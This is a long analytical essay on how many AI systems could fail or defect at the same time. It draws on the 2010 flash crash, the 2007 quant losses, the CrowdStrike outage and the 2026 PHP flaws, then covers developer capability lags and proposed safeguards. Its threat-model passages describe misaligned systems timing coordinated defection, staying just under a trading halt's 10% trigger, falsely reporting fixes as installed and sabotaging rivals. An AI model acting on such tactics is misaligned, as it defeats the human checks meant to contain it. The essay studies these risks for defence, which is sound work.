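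Aldrich and colleagues suggest another possible reason for the recovery, which is that traders could trust the public price feed again. During the crash, some share trades reached the feed late and without a warning label, so traders may have been looking at old prices. Labels started to appear shortly after the pause. In the regulators' timeline, however, the futures price steadied as soon as trading resumed, before the labels appeared. That favours the pause as the explanation, but both could be true, and nobody can test whether the market would have recovered without the pause.

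The firms' own pauses seem to have made matters worse. When one firm pauses, selling continues with one fewer buyer, whereas a pause by the exchange stops buyers and sellers together. Cut-offs that each company designs for its own AI agents could have the same flaw. For example, if twenty freight brokers each suspend their agents because loads aren't being moved, the backlog will grow.

*The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2010) concluded from CFTC trading records that fast traders had worsened the crash but hadn't caused it. It recommended short market-wide pauses with a planned procedure for reopening. Regulators introduced a five-minute pause for any share whose price changed by 10% within five minutes. FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash* reports that a government advisory committee thought a five-second trading pause had worked well but might be too short if major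 news broke. The new safeguards performed poorly on 24 August 2015, when the prices of many investment funds diverged from the value of their holdings.

### Funds with the same shares

In August 2007 losses spread between hedge funds that had little idea how much they had in common. These funds used computer models to choose hundreds of shares to buy and hundreds to bet against, balanced so that a general rise or fall in the market would largely cancel out. In the week of 6 August several of them lost far more than their models allowed for. By the following week, newspapers were reporting that some of the industry's most consistently profitable funds had lost 5% to 30% so far that month. The finance chief of Goldman Sachs spoke of "25-standard deviation moves, several days in a row". On the usual bell curve, even one such move would not be expected in the history of the universe, so the assumptions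 behind the calculation were wrong.

In *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?*, Khandani and Lo (2007) suggest that one or more large funds had to close positions quickly, possibly to cover losses on mortgages or other loans. Closing these positions lowered the prices of shares the funds owned and raised the prices of those they had bet against. Other funds had used similar methods to choose much the same shares, so they lost money too and cut their positions, which moved prices further.

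Borrowing speeds up this process. Suppose a fund has $10 million of its own and $80 million in positions. If the positions lose 2%, the fund loses $1.6 million, or 16% of its own money. To bring its positions back to eight times its own money, it must sell $11.2 million of shares, which pushes prices down and causes losses at other funds that hold them.

Most of the damage came between Tuesday and Thursday. Prices partly reversed on Friday, and funds that had already sold missed some of the recovery. The losses seem to have ended simply because the forced selling stopped.

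Khandani and Lo call their hypotheses tentative because the funds kept their records secret. They instead simulated a simple strategy of buying the previous day's worst-performing shares and betting against the best, and found that it lost money in the same week. The strategy had shown no sign of stress during the financial crisis of August 1998. They think such strategies had since attracted more money and used more borrowing. In a later paper, *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?* (2011), Khandani and Lo used transaction data to date the selling more precisely, to 45 minutes on the morning of 1 August and a longer burst on 6 August. Firms that normally stand ready to buy and sell began withdrawing some of their money on 8 August.

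The managers had days to respond, compared with minutes in 2010, but the extra time didn't help much because they didn't know how much their positions overlapped. It was sensible for each fund to cut its risk, but doing so hurt the others. Companies that use AI agents could face a similar problem, since few of them know which models their competitors' agents run on. The comparison with 1998 is also a reason not to rely on old tests, because systems that once failed separately may fail together after more companies adopt them.

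### One update and 8.5 million computers

At 04:09 Universal Time on 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent an update to Falcon, a program that watches customers' computers for signs of attack. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) describes this as part of regular operations. The update made Falcon read memory outside the area it was supposed to use, and because Falcon runs in the core of Windows, Windows crashed too. Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update* reports that the company withdrew the update at 05:27 and had relied on testing from March.

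By then about 8.5 million computers had crashed, or more than 100,000 a minute. Microsoft estimated that this was under 1% of all Windows machines, according to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike*, but they included computers at hospitals, airlines and television stations. The percentage of systems that fail is therefore a poor guide to the damage.

The outage was a common-cause failure. CrowdStrike's *Technical Details on Today's Outage* explains that computers running Linux or macOS didn't use the faulty file and kept working. An organisation with a mix of operating systems therefore had some protection, even if it used Falcon on all of them.

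Withdrawing the update stopped more computers from crashing but didn't repair those that already had. Many crashed again each time they restarted, before they could download a correction. Technicians often had to start each computer in a special mode and delete the faulty file by hand. If the disk was encrypted, they also needed a recovery key, and CrowdStrike's *Tech Alert Windows crashes related to Falcon Sensor* (2024) links to instructions for retrieving keys from several management systems. If each repair took 15 minutes, fixing 8.5 million machines would take over two million hours. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) reports that on 29 July, ten days after the update, the number of Windows machines connected to Falcon was about 99% of what it had been before the update.

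Recovery times also varied between customers. Most US airlines were flying normally again fairly soon, but Delta cancelled over 7,000 flights and didn't return to normal until 25 July.

Sending the update to a few customers first would have greatly reduced the damage. A first batch of 1% would have crashed about 85,000 computers, which would still have been a serious failure for CrowdStrike but would have given everyone else warning.

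Rival AI services can depend on a shared supplier in the same way. Two developers may train their models separately but rent computers from the same cloud company, or send their traffic through the same network firm. A fault at that supplier would cut off both models. A freight broker that kept a second developer's model as a backup could then lose its main agents and its backup together. Agents that lose their model will usually stop, which is safer than acting wrongly but leaves the work undone.

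### The PHP flaws of October 2026

A flaw in shared software can also cause no harm for years until an attacker uses it. The programming language PHP runs on some 70% of websites. Whittaker (2026) writes in *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over yet* that researchers found several worrying bugs in PHP in 2024, but nobody fixed them because they seemed impossible to exploit. In 2026 the security firm Calif, with help from AI, worked out how to attack websites through PHP. Calif's *php2shell* (2026) credits Calif, OpenAI and the security firm Wiz with discovering two critical flaws.

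The flaws were in PHP itself, so an attacker could use them against sites built with WordPress, Drupal, Joomla and other separately written programs. They were more than a decade old, but people had become better able to exploit them. A shared bug that engineers reasonably leave alone one year may therefore become dangerous the next.

Technical details leaked before the fixes were ready. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) dates the first attempted attacks to 17 October, four days before PHP's developers released corrected versions. According to InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026), website operators spent the day of the release working out whether they used PHP, where to get the fix and how to check that it had worked. *PHP2Shell explained* (Kerner, 2026) describes a worldwide rush to install the fixes.

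Arghire describes "mass activity" by attackers shortly after the release, but attempts are much easier to count than successful break-ins. On the evening of 21 October, Recorded Future reported in *PHP2Shell Exploitation* (2026) that nobody had established how many attacks had succeeded, and that published attack programs varied in how well they worked. By 30 October, Whittaker judged that people had largely averted a wave of hacks. Ferreira's headline in *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* (2026) describes the attack as ravaging servers, which goes further than the other accounts.

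It is hard to say how much credit the quick response deserves because, as with the year 2000 repairs, there is no comparison group of websites that went without it. Some danger also remained, since many servers ran outdated versions of PHP, and Fadilpašić (2026), in *Experts reveal another major PHP2Shell bug*, reported a related flaw that wouldn't get an emergency fix.

CrowdStrike can change its customers' software within minutes, so it can protect their computers quickly, but it can break them just as quickly. PHP's developers publish a new version, and thousands of operators decide when to install it. That makes a faulty update less likely to hit everyone at the same time, but it leaves old flaws unfixed for longer. AI models that people use over the internet are updated more like CrowdStrike's software, because the developer can replace the model for every customer at once.

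### When the failing systems also do the repairs

In three of these cases, people or machines outside the failing systems limited the damage. The trading pause in 2010 was triggered by a simple rule on the exchange's computers that compared prices with a limit, so it would still have been triggered if every trading firm had used the same faulty AI model. But the pause helped because buyers came back, and they might not have done so if they had all relied on that model to value shares. Pausing is also only an option when an activity can safely stop for a while, which is true of share trading but not of a power grid.

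Manual operation also has limits, as traders found when they faced ten times their usual volume. Kolt and colleagues expect a similar problem with AI. Human oversight may not work across very large numbers of organisations, so automated oversight may become necessary despite its risks. They also argue for intervening early with little information rather than waiting for more, because a cascade may become too large to contain in the meantime.

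Xing and Lin suggest recovery agents that would watch other AI agents, reverse their harmful actions and return them to an earlier safe state, though they list this as an open research problem. Such agents could be much faster than repairing machines by hand with recovery keys, as technicians did after the 2024 CrowdStrike outage, which affected 8.5 million computers. But if the recovery agents ran on the same model as the agents they were repairing, one fault could disable both.

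CrowdStrike's failure came close to this, because Falcon was the monitoring software. Fortunately, the failure was very obvious, because it crashed the computers. An AI monitor might instead keep reporting that all was well, in which case nobody would begin repairs. People also still had working phones and unaffected computers they could use to look up instructions. If AI agents had run the help desks, stored the recovery keys and scheduled the technicians, and had failed in the same update, repairs would have taken more than two million hours of work.

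An agent that installed fixes automatically might have patched the PHP flaws within minutes of the release. But an attacker who had broken into a server in the four days before the release could also have taken control of the agent and made it report that the fix was installed. The operator would need a separate way to check that it was.

The August 2007 losses fit this pattern less well. No one repaired anything, and the funds' models were working much as their designers intended. Better automation might only have made each fund sell sooner.

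### Why the record may look too reassuring

Society recovered from all of these events, which is partly why there are good reports on them. If a cascade had permanently destroyed civilisation, nobody would be around to study it, so the record would contain no such disaster whether the risk had been tiny or fairly large. This argument is weaker for smaller catastrophes. If automated systems had ruined one country, people elsewhere would know about it, so the lack of any such case is evidence that past systems weren't that dangerous.

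The evidence is still limited. Even if there had been 20 comparable cascades and society had recovered from every one, the chance of not recovering from the next could be as high as 14% without making that record very surprising. Past dependence on automation is also a poor guide to a world where AI does most of the monitoring and repair. On the other hand, investigators write about the worst failures and seldom about the thousands of small ones that stopped at the first company, which biases the record toward overstating the risk.

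None of the systems in these cases had aims of its own. The trading programs didn't try to get around the pause, and the faulty Falcon update didn't hide from technicians. The fund managers of 2007 come closest, since they had a reason to sell first if they expected others to sell, but they were people trying to limit their losses. A misaligned AI system could study a safeguard and stay just within its limits. For example, a program could push a share down steadily by 9% every five minutes without triggering the rule that pauses trading after a 10% change in five minutes. The share would lose 43% of its value in half an hour.

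## How close together rival developers reach the same capabilities

The trading programs of 2010 couldn't have planned a way around a trading pause, but a capable enough AI system might. A misaligned system without that ability would probably lose by defecting, so it would have a reason to behave well. If rival developers' systems gain the ability within a few weeks of one another, several could become dangerous in the same period, even if they share no components, exchange no messages and don't depend on each other's work. If there is any advantage in waiting for the others to defect, the systems would have another reason to act together.

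Whether a given lag between developers makes their systems' failures simultaneous depends on how long people take to respond to the first failure. Suppose company A's system becomes able to defect successfully on 1 January and company B's on 1 April, and each defects as soon as it can. If people need six months to detect and correct the first failure, they are still working on it in April, so the two failures count as simultaneous. If they need only one month, they finish by 1 February and have two months to look for the same problem at company B before its system can defect.

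Those two months help company B only if it hears about the failure, which company A might prefer to keep quiet. A system could also wait after it becomes able to act. If company A's system waited two and a half months to improve its chances, and company B's acted as soon as it could, the failures would come about two weeks apart.

### Four close finishes

Rival developers have announced similar capabilities close together at least four times since the spring of 2025.

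| Capability | Announcement or release | When the ability existed |
|---|---|---|
| Possible help with making biological weapons | Anthropic, 22 May 2025; OpenAI, 17 July; Google, 1 August | Unclear, since none of the companies had confirmed it |
| Gold-medal score on the International Mathematical Olympiad | OpenAI, 19 July 2025; Google DeepMind, 21 July | By those dates, possibly well before |
| Long cyberattacks on simulated networks | Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026; OpenAI's GPT-5.5, 23 April | Before the announcement for Mythos Preview, which partner organisations were already using |
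| Refuting the Exponential Time Hypothesis | Anthropic and OpenAI, 26 October 2026 | By 16 October at Anthropic and by 26 October at OpenAI |

The biological warnings are the weakest of the four as evidence about ability. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company prepared stronger safeguards for models it expected to release soon. It then released Claude Opus 4 with these safeguards without having determined whether the model needed them. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), published that July, the company had no definitive evidence that the agent could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, but chose to be cautious. The agent did about as well on OpenAI's tests of dangerous capabilities as o3, which the company had released three months earlier.

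Google's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) came out two weeks after OpenAI's. According to the technology news site The Decoder, Google's review found that the model may have reached an early-warning level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Within ten weeks, three companies had decided they could no longer rule out a danger. This could be because their models were similar or because their safety policies were.

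The Olympiad results came close together largely because of the competition's schedule. OpenAI and Google DeepMind tried the same new problems in the same month, so neither could have announced its result earlier, however good its model was.

The cyber results allow a more direct comparison, because the same outside body tested both models. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, describes a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network. Mythos Preview completed it in six of ten attempts and GPT-5.5 in three of ten. Mythos Preview also completed a second simulation, which no model had done before. Neither network had active defenders, so the results don't establish that either model could break into a well-protected company.

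The mathematical result of October 2026 is the best evidence that rivals can reach a new ability almost together. The Exponential Time Hypothesis, proposed in 1999, held that a standard logic problem called 3-SAT can't be solved without a running time that grows exponentially. Voss (2026), in *AI Models Independently Refute 27-Year-Old ETH Conjecture*, dates the core discovery to 16 October and the two companies' announcements to 26 October. People had failed to settle the question for 27 years, and then two companies' models settled it separately. (The refutation has no practical use yet. Anthropic's algorithm beats brute force only on problems with more than 10^10000 variables.)

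The same-day announcement was probably due more to rivalry than to chance. There is also a selection effect, because people notice the coincidence when two companies solve the same problem at the same time, but not the problems that only one of them solves. *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that OpenAI announced its refutation alongside other results in mathematics and quantum physics. A fair estimate of how closely the companies match would have to count the results that only one of them achieved.

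### Finished models and released models

A model can have an ability for months before the public can use it. OpenAI presented o3 on 20 December 2024 and released it on 16 April 2025, according to Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress. Google gave the full version of its gold-medal mathematics model only to selected mathematicians and researchers, and the version it sold performed at bronze-medal level. Ability can also rise without a new release. The version of Mythos Preview that completed both of AISI's simulations was later than the one AISI first tested.

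Release dates can therefore make developers look closer together than they are. Suppose company A finishes a model on 1 December and releases it on 1 April, while company B finishes an equally capable one in mid-April and releases it on 1 May. The releases are a month apart, but company A had the capability four and a half months before company B. Release dates can also make developers look further apart than they are, for example if the company that releases second finished first.

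The earlier date matters more for a system that could defect from inside its developer's own computers. But a model doesn't run freight, payments or power until it is deployed, so the release date matters more for a collapse of those services.

### Measuring the lag

The lag among the leading developers shrinks after each release and then grows until the next. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the top model on Epoch's index of general ability has changed 17 times since February 2024, and that a typical model stayed on top for about seven weeks. The seven-week figure is for models rather than companies, so some of the changes may be a company's new model overtaking its previous one.

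On 5 February 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI released models that score 155.3 and 155.9 on this index, a difference much smaller than the uncertainty in either score. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro followed two weeks later with 156.6. Developers can fall much further behind between releases. In one comparison of releases from 2024 to early 2026, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had each at some point been about six or seven months behind the trend for the best models.

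Users barely notice the differences between rival developers' models. Stanford University's AI institute (Stanford HAI, 2026) compared ratings based on people's votes between pairs of answers. In March 2026, Anthropic had 1,503 points and OpenAI had 1,481. If these ratings work as they do in chess, people would prefer the Anthropic model's answer about 53% of the time. But two models that users like almost equally can still differ greatly in how well they attack a network.

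Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are further behind. Epoch AI found that they lagged the best closed models by an average of four months between January and May 2026, or six on a stricter test. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, found that GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, was about as capable overall as OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from the previous December. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put GLM-5.2 four to seven months behind in cyberattacks, compared with six to ten months for the open models it tested in 2025. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a slightly longer lag for the model's successor in October. Epoch AI also found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by seven months on average since 2023.

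| Comparison | Lag | Simultaneous if the response takes 1 month? | If it takes 6 months? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, by announcement | Under 1 month | Yes | Yes |
| Open-weight behind closed models, general ability (Epoch AI) | 4 months on average | No | Yes |
| GLM-5.2, general ability (CAISI) | About 6 months | No | Borderline |
| GLM-5.2, cyberattacks (AISI) | 4 to 7 months | No | Probably |
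| GLM-5.3, cyberattacks (Epoch AI) | 6 to 7 months | No | Borderline |
| Chinese behind American models (Epoch AI) | 7 months on average, from 4 to 14 | No | Sometimes |

These numbers depend a good deal on the method. Epoch AI found an average gap of 8 points between open and closed models, and found that the best score rises by about 14 points a year. Dividing the gap by that rate gives a lag of nearly seven months, not four. The four-month figure is shorter because it counts an open model as having caught up unless the older closed model was clearly better. The blogger scaling01 points out in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that companies release models every few weeks or months, so a trailing model rarely has an exact match among earlier ones. The estimated lag therefore depends on whether the trailing model is compared with the next better model or the next worse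 one.

Benchmarks may also understate how far open models trail closed ones. Epoch says that open models tend to do worse than closed ones on private tests, plausibly because their developers optimize more for public tests, and that leading companies sometimes hold back their best models. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) adds that closed models tend to be more robust than open ones with similar scores. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues are more impressed by open models. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (2026), they judge that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and agent tasks behind Anthropic's revenue growth. But a model that does most paid work well might still be too unreliable to defect successfully.

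### How long a response might take

The lags between developers matter only relative to the time people would need to correct a misaligned model that many organisations use, which nobody has measured. The reaction to Mythos Preview gives a rough idea. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that 21 organisations disclosed about 1,500 serious software flaws in June 2026, more than three and a half times the monthly record before Mythos. Anthropic had announced what the model could do two months earlier, and a rival model, GPT-5.5, had been available since April, well before the repairs were over.

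There are established ways to report and fix software flaws. Working out why a model turned on its operators, and whether a competitor's model would do the same, could easily take longer than fixing a software flaw. But a developer that runs a model on its own computers can withdraw it from every customer at once, so the correction might be quick once someone noticed the problem.

Nobody can withdraw an open-weight model. AISI points out that people can copy it, remove its safeguards and run it where no one can monitor it. The response time for such a model may therefore have no upper limit, in which case any model that later reached the same capabilities would count as having done so simultaneously with the first. AISI treats the lag before open models catch up with closed ones as time for defenders to prepare, which seems right for misuse by criminals. The lag would also help against defection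 if the danger appeared in a closed model first.

### Why rivals stay close

One reason rival developers reach similar capabilities is that they train with similar amounts of computing power. In the second half of 2025, Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai each released an open-weight model that Epoch AI estimates took between 4.2 and 4.8 × 10²⁴ calculations to train. The four models' scores differed by less than two points. But more computing power doesn't always produce a higher score. By Epoch's speculative estimates, xAI used more than seven times as much to train Grok 4 as OpenAI used for GPT-5, and Grok 4 scored slightly lower.

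Methods also spread between developers. In September 2024 OpenAI released its first model trained to reason at length, and in January 2025 DeepSeek published a method for training such a model. Even when a developer doesn't publish its method, its rivals learn from the release that the capability is possible, so they know where to spend their money.

Researchers who change employers take with them knowledge of which approaches worked and which failed. Meta set up a new laboratory in the summer of 2025 and recruited heavily from rivals. In February 2026 its best model on Epoch's index was more than a year and a half behind the leaders, but in April its Muse Spark scored about the same as Anthropic's best model of two months earlier. Meta also spent enormous sums on computers, so it is unclear how much of the recovery came from the new staff.

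Distillation, or training on another model's output, can shorten the lag further. Developers usually can't do this until the leading model is available to use, so distillation is a better explanation for rivals catching up quickly than for their reaching a capability at the same time. The new model may also pick up some of the leading model's faults, which, as with shared training data, would make the two more likely to be misaligned in the same way.

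Finally, companies consider their rivals' releases when choosing their own release dates. Z.ai released GLM-5 six days after Anthropic released Opus 4.6, and Fast Company Middle East reports that people on social media called GLM-5 a cut-price alternative. But GLM-5 scored almost nine points lower than Opus 4.6 on Epoch's index, about level with o3, which came out ten months earlier. The six-day gap is therefore very weak evidence of how close together the two companies reached the same ability.

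### From ability to defection

Passing a threshold doesn't give a system a motive to use its new ability. Both models in AISI's tests attacked the simulated network because the testers told them to. Since 2024, rival developers have reached many new capabilities at nearly the same time, with no known joint defection by their systems. This is only mildly reassuring, because those capabilities may have been too weak for a defection to be worthwhile. A short lag between rivals is dangerous only if both systems are misaligned, which is much more likely if something links their alignment, such as similar training methods.

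There may be no sharp threshold of ability at which a system would attack. If a system needed a 25% chance of success before it would attack, both Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 would have qualified on AISI's 32-step simulation. At 50% only Mythos Preview would have qualified, and at 90% neither would have. Small differences in ability can also mean long delays. In February 2026 AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks that models could complete had doubled every 4.7 months. On that trend, a developer whose model could complete tasks only half as long as a rival's was nearly five months behind.

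Faster progress could shorten or lengthen the time between rival developers reaching the same capabilities. If the best score rose by 28 points a year instead of 14, an 8-point gap would close in under four months, and people would probably not respond any faster. But if AI speeds up AI research, the leader gets the benefit first and the gap may grow. The leader's unreleased model could then cross the threshold months before anyone else's. That model might sabotage its rivals, which would be closer to one system's treacherous turn than to a simultaneous failure of many. Its developer might also discover the problem in time to warn the others.

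The threshold can also move, because it depends on how well people can defend themselves. In a hypothetical case, an AI system benefits from defecting once it scores above 160 on Epoch's index, and three developers' systems score 158, 156 and 152. If each gains 14 points a year, they cross the threshold after about two, three and seven months. But if a war or a large cyberattack weakens human defences enough to lower the threshold to 150, all three cross it at once.

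## Expert estimates and proposed safeguards

Nobody can calculate the chance that several rival AI systems would become dangerous together and then defect, so the only estimates come from asking experts. The most specific survey dates from August 2020, when Alexis Carlier, Sam Clarke and Jonas Schuett contacted 135 researchers in AI safety and governance and received 75 replies. They asked each researcher to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe, such as human extinction, and to divide the probability among five scenarios and an "other" option.

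On average, the respondents gave 16% to part II of *What failure looks like*, in which many influence-seeking systems fail catastrophically. They gave 18% to part I, in which people gradually lose influence to systems that pursue easily measured goals, and 16% to a takeover by a single system. The rest went to war, misuse and other scenarios.

The single-system and many-system scenarios tied, even though the single-system one had received far more scrutiny. But the average estimates were close to the 17% that someone who knew nothing would give each of the six options. The averages came from wide disagreement, not from respondents splitting the probability evenly. For every scenario, at least one person's estimate was 70% or higher, and 96% of respondents gave some scenario 10% or less. Their median confidence in their answers was 2 on a scale from 0 to 6, where 0 meant choosing at random.

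The 16% isn't an estimate of simultaneous failure either. The question described systems that had accidentally learned to seek influence but didn't specify how close together they would fail, so a respondent could have included defections spread over ten years. A collapse caused only by malfunction would have belonged under "other". The figure is also conditional on a catastrophe having happened, so someone who thought there was a 10% chance of one would put the chance of this version at 1.6%.

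Estimates of AI risk also vary with the respondents' field. Astral Codex Ten's *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks* describes an earlier survey by Müller and Bostrom. People in the philosophy of AI and other speculative fields put the chance of an existential catastrophe at around 20%, while technical AI researchers put it at around 7%. Carlier, Clarke and Schuett surveyed only people who worked on safety and governance, many of whom had probably read the same essays. These respondents answered two years before the release of ChatGPT, when hardly any company used AI agents.

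Newer surveys mostly ask about total risk. In a large survey by the research group AI Impacts, the median machine-learning researcher seemed to put the chance of extinction from human-level AI at 5–10%. No survey since 2020 seems to have separated the failure of many systems from a takeover by a single system. A useful survey would have to set a time limit for the failures and ask about malfunction and defection separately.

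### Insurers and financial authorities

Insurers have studied shared AI failures because their business depends on customers' losses coming at different times. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 companies, each with a 1% chance per year of an AI failure that costs $1 million. It expects to pay $10 million a year. If the failures are independent, the chance of paying more than $20 million is less than 0.2%. If they always happen together, the insurer pays nothing in most years and $1 billion about once a century.

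On 23 November 2026, Zurich Insurance Group and the University of St. Gallen published *The AI resilience challenge*, a study of how AI failures could affect many companies. Cueto (2026), in *Zurich warns separate AI systems can fail together*, describes the study's two mechanisms. Concentration means companies rely on the same provider, model or infrastructure, so one disruption affects them all. Correlation means separate systems fail in similar ways because they have similar data, architecture or decision logic, even if no supplier has an outage. Both are forms of common-cause failure, and neither requires a cascade or a decision to defect.

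Using several AI providers may give less protection than companies expect. Business Quarter's *Shared AI weaknesses threaten business resilience* (2026) explains that applications from different suppliers may run on the same underlying model or cloud service. Even applications that share neither may make similar bad decisions. Netzwoche's *HSG und Zurich warnen vor schwer erkennbaren KI-Risiken* (2026) adds that these connections may stay hidden until complaints, claims or lawsuits accumulate at several companies. By then the first error could be months old, so unnoticed mistakes in loan decisions could count as simultaneous failures more easily than obvious crashes could.

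The researchers interviewed 36 Zurich executives and 14 outside specialists between July and September 2026. They sorted risks into four zones, from limited losses with clear causes to systemic losses that hardly anyone could assess in advance. Netzwoche notes that the zones are conceptual and do not include failure probabilities. The study usefully describes what could go wrong, but the experiments on shared errors are much better evidence that separately developed models fail in similar ways.

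Zurich also has a commercial interest, since worried companies buy more insurance. Fear of systemic losses can justify higher premiums and narrower cover. It also strengthens the case for governments to share the largest losses, which the researchers think may be necessary. But an insurer that underestimates systemic losses can go bankrupt, so it has good reason to take them seriously.

Other firms in the insurance industry have reached similar conclusions. The reinsurance broker Gallagher Re warned that flaws in widely used models could cause losses across industries and countries at the same time, as Bolivar reports in *Gallagher Re identifies systemic risk from AI model failures*. Another broker, Lockton Re, and the AI insurer Armilla concluded in a report quoted by Asia Insurance Review that loss histories and other standard tools become unreliable for systemic AI risk. These firms have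 much the same commercial interest as Zurich, so their agreement adds only a little evidence.

The study treats insurability as a test of whether AI risks remain manageable. Rising premiums, lower coverage limits and new exclusions could be early warnings, and outsiders can look for them in the insurance market. Cueto cites an August 2026 Reuters report that insurers including QBE, MSIG and Beazley were mostly clarifying how existing cyber policies apply to AI rather than adding exclusions. This is mildly reassuring, though insurers can be slow to recognise a new risk.

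Financial authorities have focused on AI systems that make the same trades. In November 2024 the Financial Stability Board, an international group of regulators, warned that common models and data sources could make trading, lending and pricing more correlated and worsen a crisis. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee gave a similar warning in April 2025. It added that a trading model might learn that market stress is profitable and act to make it more likely, which would be closer to defection than to malfunction.

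These warnings have a precedent in the hedge funds that sold the same shares in August 2007, though those funds used much simpler models than today's AI. Firms still keep their trading methods secret, so regulators would need much better data to know whether AI has made firms' trades more alike.

### What each safeguard can do

*Load-Bearing* (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment paper on critical infrastructure, argues that the United States should add safeguards now, before reversing course becomes too costly or impractical. As AI displaces workers, people will have fewer opportunities to step in. The paper compares this situation to that of utilities, which began connecting their systems to the internet in the 1990s and have struggled with cyberattacks ever since.

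AI and infrastructure depend on each other. AI helps manage power grids, and data centres need electricity, water and telecommunications. A long blackout could therefore shut down the AI that engineers need to restore power.

The main proposals address different routes to simultaneous failure.

| Safeguard | Route it addresses | Main cost | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several suppliers | Common cause; also coordinated defection if the systems' goals differ | More testing and integration | Mixed, because separate models share many errors |
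| Staggered updates | Common causes that arrive in an update | Slower security fixes | Strong for faults that appear quickly |
| Automatic halts | Cascade | Lost work and false alarms | Fairly good for financial markets |
| Tested manual fallback | All three, by limiting the harm | Paying people to maintain skills they rarely use | Good for short or local failures |
| Dependency maps | Common cause and cascade, by revealing weak points | Staff time and disclosure of secrets | Mostly expert advice |
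| Limits on what systems may do | Cascade and coordinated defection | Slower work | Mostly theory and analogy |

### Several suppliers

Suppose each supplier of AI models has a 1% chance per year of a serious fault. If 100 freight brokers all use one supplier's model, the chance that they all fail together is 1% per year. If the brokers divide evenly among four suppliers, and a tenth of each supplier's faults affect all four, the chance falls to about 0.1% under the beta-factor model.

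Diversity can also make cascades more likely. With four independent suppliers, the chance that at least one has a fault is nearly 4%. Each fault disables only 25 brokers, which does much less harm if the failure doesn't spread. But if 25 failures are enough to disrupt hauliers and payment companies, a cascade is almost four times as likely to start as with a single supplier.

Model diversity does little to prevent coordinated defection if similar training has given the systems compatible goals. It also costs money, because staff have to test and understand every model, and some work may go to a worse one.

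### Staggered updates

Staggering updates is a cheaper safeguard. A developer might send an update to 1% of customers, wait a day, extend it to 10%, wait another day and then send it to everyone. A fault that appeared within hours, as in the CrowdStrike outage, would reach only the first 1%. But a flaw triggered by a date three months away would pass every stage, as would a misaligned system that behaved well until all the customers had it.

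The delay is harmful when an update fixes a flaw that attackers already know about. On this schedule, 99% of customers would remain exposed on the first day and 90% on the second. Developers could speed up urgent fixes but would then have less time to find mistakes in them.

### Automatic halts

Automatic halts can stop a cascade, as the pause in futures trading probably did in 2010, but they can't repair systems that a common cause has already broken. They also stop healthy systems by mistake. If a company checks 1,000 agents every day and each check has a 0.1% chance of a false alarm, it will halt about one healthy agent a day. Staff may then ignore the alarms or loosen the rules.

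If AI systems have defected, people may have to halt them from outside. Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026), in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, conclude that neither federal nor state officials in the US could lawfully cut power to an escaped AI system quickly. Officials would first have to locate the computers it was using. Even then, cutting the grid connection might not be enough, since backup power kept data centres running in two recent events when they lost grid power. If private firms refused to act, officials would realistically have to go to court.

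Colgan and colleagues think that officials would most want a power shutdown for a moderately dangerous system on identifiable hardware. A joint defection would be a harder case, because officials would have to find and stop many systems before any of them could spread. Removing backup power would make rogue systems easier to stop, but it would also make it harder to recover from accidental failures such as ordinary blackouts, when backup power keeps useful AI running while engineers restore the grid.

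### Tested manual fallback

Manual fallback is useful whatever caused the failure. Dispatchers who can arrange shipments by telephone depend less on their AI agents, whether those agents break down or defect, although hostile agents might interfere with the telephones too. Police dispatchers on the Navajo Nation and cashiers at New Zealand petrol stations kept services going manually, but only for hours or weeks and with most of the surrounding economy intact.

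Price (2026), in *Preparedness for the AI Era Requires a Reserve of Critical Workers*, warns that if employers or governments assume permanent automation is close, training and career pipelines could collapse and leave too few people for essential work. For example, if a utility stops hiring control-room operators and loses 5% of those remaining each year, about 40% will have gone after ten years, and the rest may be badly out of practice.

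A reserve can be smaller than normal capacity. Enough dispatchers to handle a tenth of the usual shipments might keep food and medicine moving, if someone had decided in advance which loads came first. But a broker that pays for spare dispatchers has higher costs than its rivals, and much of the benefit in a crisis would go to people who aren't its customers. That is a good argument for public funding or a legal requirement.

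The Zurich and St. Gallen researchers recommend that companies test whether they can override AI decisions, switch to alternatives and keep critical activities running. But testing one company at a time could give misleading results. If 100 brokers all plan to hire the same temporary workers, each plan may work in a drill, but most would fail in an emergency that affected every broker. Authorities would therefore need to test many companies together.

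This kind of planning has plenty of support. The OT Cyber Coalition, an industry group concerned with industrial control systems, argues in *The Missing Pillar of AI Security* that keeping essential services running should be central to American AI security policy. The paper makes 18 recommendations, which followed roundtables with nearly 70 participants. Practitioners' views from roundtables are weaker evidence than the results of a drill with the AI switched off.

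### Dependency maps

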